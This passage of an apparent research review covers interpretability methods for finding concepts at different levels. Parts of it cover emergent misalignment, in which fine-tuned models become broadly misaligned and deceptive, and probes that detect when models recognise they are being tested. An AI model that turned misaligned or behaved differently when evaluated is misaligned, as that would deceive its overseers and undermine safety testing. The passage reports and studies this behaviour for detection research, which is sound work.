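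Two copies with identical scores typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest apart. On this scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 is the worst possible result. Measurement noise alone would produce a difference of about 0.07. Deception was the most common source of the large differences. The differences suggest a general tendency along with several partly separate ones, although different behaviours don't prove the model has different features inside it. Each copy came from a single training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

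Looking inside the models gives mixed results too. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, by how much each pushed the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for every copy. Replacing each copy's top five with the original model's versions reduced the share of misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medicine, 51% to 13% for finance and 42% to 11% for sports. Replacing random heads from the same layers had little effect.

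That is good evidence for a shared mechanism, though the test used only nine prompts and all three datasets consist of advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a similarity between advice datasets that did not extend to insecure code. They trained copies of an Olmo model on different datasets and compared the direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers in each copy. The medical-advice and financial-advice directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical-advice and insecure-code directions were nearly unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical copy's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

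Li and colleagues conclude that no general misalignment direction works for every kind of training data, but this doesn't rule out a shared feature. If two directions each consist of a common part of length 1 and a separate part of length 3, with all the parts at right angles, their cosine similarity is only 0.1. An SAE might still isolate the common part, as it apparently did in GPT-4o, where the toxic persona latent was active after training on both advice and code. The rise to 15.3% is harder to reconcile with a single broad feature that drives all misalignment.

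They also argue that emergent misalignment isn't a change of persona. Their misaligned copies gave more evil answers to questions that the original model represented as closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and evil. Models that had only been told to act evil showed no such trend on average, but they varied widely. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 for the model with evil instructions and −0.65 for the misaligned copy, so this measure didn't distinguish the two. A persona could also be easier to activate with some questions than others. Their results show that the disposition is stronger on some questions than others, but they don't rule out a general disposition.

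*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven. It reports that training changed activations in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. Together, these studies are more consistent with a shared component plus others that depend on the subject and format of the training data than with one feature or a set of unrelated ones.

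### Harmfulness and being tested

Other research suggests that models have some general machinery for producing harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified parameters that help a model write one kind of harmful answer, such as malware, and set them to zero, except for any that were important for ordinary tasks. Zeroing no more than about 0.001% of the model's parameters greatly reduced harmful answers, including kinds that hadn't been used to choose the parameters. To keep the test fair, they excluded examples that belonged to both kinds, such as malware that steals personal data.

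Labels for malware, hate speech and physical harm would therefore each cover only part of what these parameters do. But "harmfulness" is too broad, because the altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers. Producing harm and recognising it are at least partly separate, and a unit described as "harmful content" could be involved in either. The "harmfulness" label may also be slightly inaccurate, because the altered models refused more harmless questions about finance. This suggests that some of the parameters relate to whatever the model has learned to refuse, harmful or not.

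A model's recognition that it is being tested also spans subjects, since a test can be about chemistry, programming or ethics. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could distinguish tests from ordinary use in all six models studied, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer. Random probes didn't do this, so the result isn't just a general property of the activations. However, a probe could reach that score by combining several narrow clues, such as multiple-choice formatting and unrealistic scenarios. A probe that was trained on some kinds of test and also worked on very different ones would be better evidence of a single broad feature.

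### Are broad features easy to find anyway?

In some ways, a broad feature should be easier to find than a narrow one. It is active in many situations, so examples are plentiful, and a probe can be trained on them without a latent or a description. Comparing models also works well, and Wang and colleagues needed only one misaligned copy to find the most relevant latents. Ranking latents from the training data alone, without questions that reveal misalignment, still put the four strongest in the top 75 out of 2.1 million. The toxic persona latent also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which their tests detected no misalignment.

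Some apparently broad features may also be artefacts of how researchers describe and score them. Many scoring methods barely penalise a description that is too broad, and "miscellaneous fiction" could be what a describer writes when it can't find the real pattern. Comparisons between models can also mislead, because training changes more than the disposition being studied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in answer length largely explained why misaligned models seemed to recover after very few good examples. A latent for short answers could rise in such a comparison and have nothing to do with misalignment. Steering helps to rule out such latents, so it matters that Wang and colleagues tested the effects of latents before naming them.

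Wang and colleagues point out that these successes came in favourable conditions. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could measure it easily and had a copy of the model from just before a short period of training. If a disposition develops gradually over a model's whole training, there may be no otherwise similar copy that lacks it. Researchers could still train a probe, but they would need examples from enough different subjects that the probe couldn't succeed by learning to detect just one subject.

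## How can researchers look for concepts at several levels?

A search for concepts at one level can miss features at another. The most direct remedy is to build a model that has to use concepts at more than one level.

### Building the levels in

A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture for concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked beak" or "black wings", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. A person can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any scores that are wrong. The original 2020 version needed training pictures with a label for every concept. In later "label-free" versions, a language model suggests the concepts and CLIP estimates how well each one fits a picture.

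Most of these models have one list of concepts and one list of classes. In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) cite Rosch's research on the basic level as a reason to add a second level. They think people will find a prediction of "chickadee" easier to follow if the model first identifies a bird and then points to its soft grey back. Their model uses broad concepts to classify a picture as a dog and narrower ones to classify the dog as a Tibetan mastiff.

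On ImageNet, the model names the right class for 75.5% of pictures, compared with 72.0% for an earlier label-free model with one level. Giving the earlier model as many concepts as both levels combined raised its accuracy only to 72.1%, so having more concepts doesn't explain the difference. But another one-level model reached 75.3%, so a model can reach similar accuracy without a second level.

The broad level is less accurate than the narrow level even at finding the broad category. Its answer was right for 81.5% of ImageNet pictures, while looking up the broad category of the narrow answer gave the right one for 87.8%. The two answers contradicted each other for about 16% of the pictures, for example when the broad answer was "cat" and the narrow answer was "golden retriever".

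Any benefit must therefore come from the explanations. Fifty people rated explanations of 35 predictions on a scale of 1 to 5. The two-level model's explanations averaged 3.39 for helping people understand the prediction and 3.38 for accuracy, while the earlier model's averaged 2.85 and 2.84. The raters couldn't check what had happened inside either model, so the accuracy ratings mostly measure how plausible the explanations sounded.

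Xie and colleagues used only two levels. They left out "animal" because its typical features, such as being alive and breathing, are hard to see in a picture. They also left out levels such as "canine" because the names can be unfamiliar and the concepts too similar to those at neighbouring levels. Their upper level isn't reliably the basic level, though. GPT-4 sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 groups, while Wang and Cottrell found 308 basic-level categories in the same dataset.

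### From fruit to apples to red apples

That approach needs a list of concepts for each level. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) need only the broadest list in *Digging Deeper*. They start with a model trained to recognise concepts such as "contains fruit" and train a tree-structured sparse autoencoder on the numbers that represent each concept. The autoencoder has 4,096 main latents, each with 512 narrower ones that can be active only when the main latent is. Ideally, a main latent would pick out apples and one of its narrower latents would pick out red apples.

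They tested this on computer-generated pictures of kitchens, where they knew every ingredient. The average AUROC was 0.80 for ingredients such as apples and 0.79 for varieties such as red apples, although the first model had not been given labels for either.

Those averages leave out the failures, because Hill and colleagues matched each known label to the discovered concept that fitted it best and excluded discovered concepts that had no match above 0.7. The test of the third level was also small, because only apples, potatoes and peppers came in different varieties, 13 in all. Telling these varieties apart helped the model with its main task, which was to identify recipes. For example, apple crumble used one variety of apple, and salad used the other four. Separating two kinds of deception may not help a network with its task in this way.

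The method takes fairly little computing time, about 100 hours on a graphics processor for all the experiments. But correcting the discovered concepts by hand improved the model's predictions in some cases and worsened them in others, particularly for the kitchens. Hill and colleagues suspect that some of the discovered labels were inaccurate or biased.

### Finding a concept before naming it

Researchers can also put off choosing a label until they have found a unit that matters. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that this is what SAEs do best. They distinguish tasks where the researcher names a concept at the start from tasks where the concept is the answer. In 113 tests of the first kind, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained on ordinary activations. This is expected, because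 an SAE loses some of the information in the activations it rebuilds.

The second kind of task includes finding out what makes people click on a headline. A researcher trains an SAE on representations of the headlines, selects the latents that best predict clicks, and only then has a language model describe them. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, but it counts as unknown because the researcher didn't know it was the one that mattered.

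The researcher can then label headlines for the described concept, without using the latent, and check whether the concept itself predicts clicks. To test the level of a description such as "protests", the researcher could also label headlines for the broader "political conflict" and the narrower "street marches" and see which of the three predicts clicks best.

Peng and colleagues also give an example in which what researchers can conclude depends on granularity. A language model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggests that the model had already planned the rhyme. A latent for animals in general would have left this unclear.

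Wang and colleagues also found the toxic persona latent before naming it, but this approach has its own drawbacks. If a researcher screens 10,000 irrelevant latents at the 1% significance level, about 100 will pass by chance, so the follow-up test needs new data. The researcher also needs an outcome to predict or a behaviour to explain, and won't find features unrelated to it.

The name, when it comes, can still be wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a library of more than 33,000 concepts named by a language model, and warns that a fluent name may hide a pattern that people wouldn't recognise as a concept. Its check uses words that are unusually common in texts with the concept. For a word *w* and a concept *c*,

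lift(*w*, *c*) = P(*w* | *c*) / P(*w*)

If "paddock" makes up one word in 1,000 in those texts and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100. As a check, someone who sees only the high-lift words tries to work out a meaningful name. This should help expose names that are too broad, since few people would see "paddock", "bridle" and "foal" and answer "animals".

### Several latents for one name

Sometimes a researcher has a name for a concept, but no single latent matches it. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) searches for a set of latents instead, using a model that generates pictures. The method generates 25 pictures of, say, dogs, and has a segmentation model outline the dog in each. It ranks the latents by how much larger their share of the total activation is inside these outlines than inside outlines of other things. It then looks for the smallest set, up to 64 latents, that lets a simple classifier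 reach 95% of the accuracy it would have with all of them. If the SAE had split "dog" into breeds, the search could return several breed latents.

Baker tested the sets by using them to remove 20 kinds of thing, such as birds and towers, from generated pictures. With an automatically chosen strength, a classifier no longer detected the target in 68% of its pictures, while 99% of pictures of other things remained recognisable. Tuning the strength for each concept raised the removal rate to 83%. An older method, SAeUron, reached 94% after tuning.

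Choosing the latents took about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron needed, but only about eight times less if we include the tuning behind the 83%.

A researcher could run the same search for "animal", "dog" and "beagle" and compare the results. This would work only for things a segmentation model can outline, so it would not work for deception.

### Inventing words

All of these methods eventually rely on existing words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should coin new ones, because people and machines divide up the world differently. For example, researchers once found a neuron that tracked positive and negative sentiment fairly well and called it the sentiment neuron. The name encourages people to assume the neuron matches their own idea of sentiment. Writing "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine",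 would remind them that it may not.

Hewitt and his co-authors think a new word should be neither too detailed nor too general. Nobody would reuse a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost no information. Category utility involves a similar trade-off between how often a label applies and how informative it is. Hewitt and his co-authors don't offer a formula for the right level, but expect useful words to last because people keep using them.

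To show that a model can learn such words, the researchers added them to the vocabulary of a Gemma model. The model learned each word from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training changed only the numbers that represent the new words, so the model behaves exactly as before when those words are absent.

One word was meant to make Gemma follow instructions about length. In the test, Gemma never met the requested length without the word and met it much more often with it. Another word was meant to make Gemma's answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma usually chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right answer. The new word greatly increased that chance.

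The researchers trained a third word to capture which answers Gemma would score highly, using answers that Gemma had scored high or low. When they then asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were extremely "not good".

These demonstrations show that a model can learn a new word, but they are weak evidence that people need one. Length and variety already have everyday names, and the difference between 3.8 and 3.2 doesn't show what Gemma means by "good".

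### Would a longer description do?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if existing words can describe anything, because long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, whereas a short word like "house" can become part of "houseboat". In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, compared with 83% for longer descriptions based on the model's own accounts of the new words and 39% for the best single existing word.

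A separate test was less favourable to new words. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that a new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for a plain instruction. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, closing 85.7% compared with 69.2% for the new word. When they used both new words at once, the results fell to 84.5% for shortness and 23.4% for suitability for children. This is some evidence against the claim that new words combine well, although the follow-up by Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations.

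A new word is most useful for a concept that has no everyday name. In the follow-up, one word stood for answers that a Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Prompts with the new word led to such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts that contained five examples instead.

Asking a model to explain a new word also exposed a possible problem with automated descriptions. For a word that meant one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the phrase also worked on a Gemini model. If the model that writes a description and the model that scores it share a meaning like this, the description could score well and still mislead human readers.

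*Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a new word on written definitions instead of examples, and requires one set of numbers to fit several definitions at once. This could produce separate words for bluffing and deception, but it can only produce words for concepts that somebody has already defined.

New words matter more if many important concepts lack a human equivalent. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls machine concepts "alien" if people can't effectively translate them into human terms, and conjectures that few or none of these are vital to a model's behaviour. Research on chess offers some support, since four top grandmasters learned concepts taken from the program AlphaZero. But the evidence is thin, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes concepts outside human categories as underexplored.

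### Scoring a unit against neighbouring labels

Researchers can also learn a good deal about a unit's level by testing it against more than one ordinary word. Suppose a latent's description is "dog", and a researcher has 2,400 labelled pictures: 100 each of beagles, poodles, huskies and boxers, 400 of cats, 400 of horses, and 1,200 with no mammals. In this taxonomy, the parent of "dog" is "mammal", its siblings are "cat" and "horse", and its children are the four breeds.

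The table gives IoU, one of the metrics that passed both label tests, for four possible latents. Each is active on 90% of the pictures in the set it responds to, and on no others.

| What the latent responds to | beagle | each other breed | dog | cat or horse | mammal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagles | 0.90 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Dogs | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Mammals | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
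| Dogs except beagles | 0 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.23 |

The score for "dog" alone can't show whether a latent is narrower or broader than "dog", because the beagle latent gets 0.23 and the mammal latent gets 0.32. Scores for the other labels make the difference clear. If one breed scores high and the other breeds score zero, "dog" is too broad a description of the latent. If "dog", "cat" and "horse" score equally, "dog" is too narrow. In the last row, "dog" is the best label, but the zero for "beagle" shows the kind of gap that feature absorption produces.

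The dog latent has an IoU of only 0.24 with "beagle", although it is active on 90% of beagles, because most of the pictures that activate it show other breeds. It therefore helps to report both the IoU and the share of each label's pictures that activate the latent. Researchers should also report how often the latent is active on pictures outside the parent category. Otherwise they could miss that a "dog" latent is also active on cars.

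The result also depends on which siblings the test includes. If they were only wolves and foxes, a latent for pets would look the same as a latent for dogs. Adding cats would distinguish the two, because only the latent for pets should fire on cats.

Labelling takes the most work. An open-vocabulary segmentation model can supply some missing labels, but a narrow category may have few pictures. Repeating the test with weaker activations included would also help, because they can make a latent look broader.

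### When there is no agreed taxonomy

Researchers studying deception would first have to decide which concepts are its parent, siblings and children. Suppose a latent is active on 90% of false denials and white lies but never on poker bluffs. The latent has a gap if bluffing is a kind of deception, but it has the right breadth if bluffing is a legitimate move in a game and therefore a sibling of deception. The activations are the same in both cases, so researchers can't use them to determine which taxonomy is correct.

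The method also works poorly for features that cut across a taxonomy. A latent for a toxic persona would have low scores for every subject, and so could a latent with no clear pattern.

In such cases, researchers can still report how often the unit is active on each specific kind of example, such as poker bluffs, white lies and false denials of dangerous knowledge. Readers can then use the results whether or not they count bluffing as deception.
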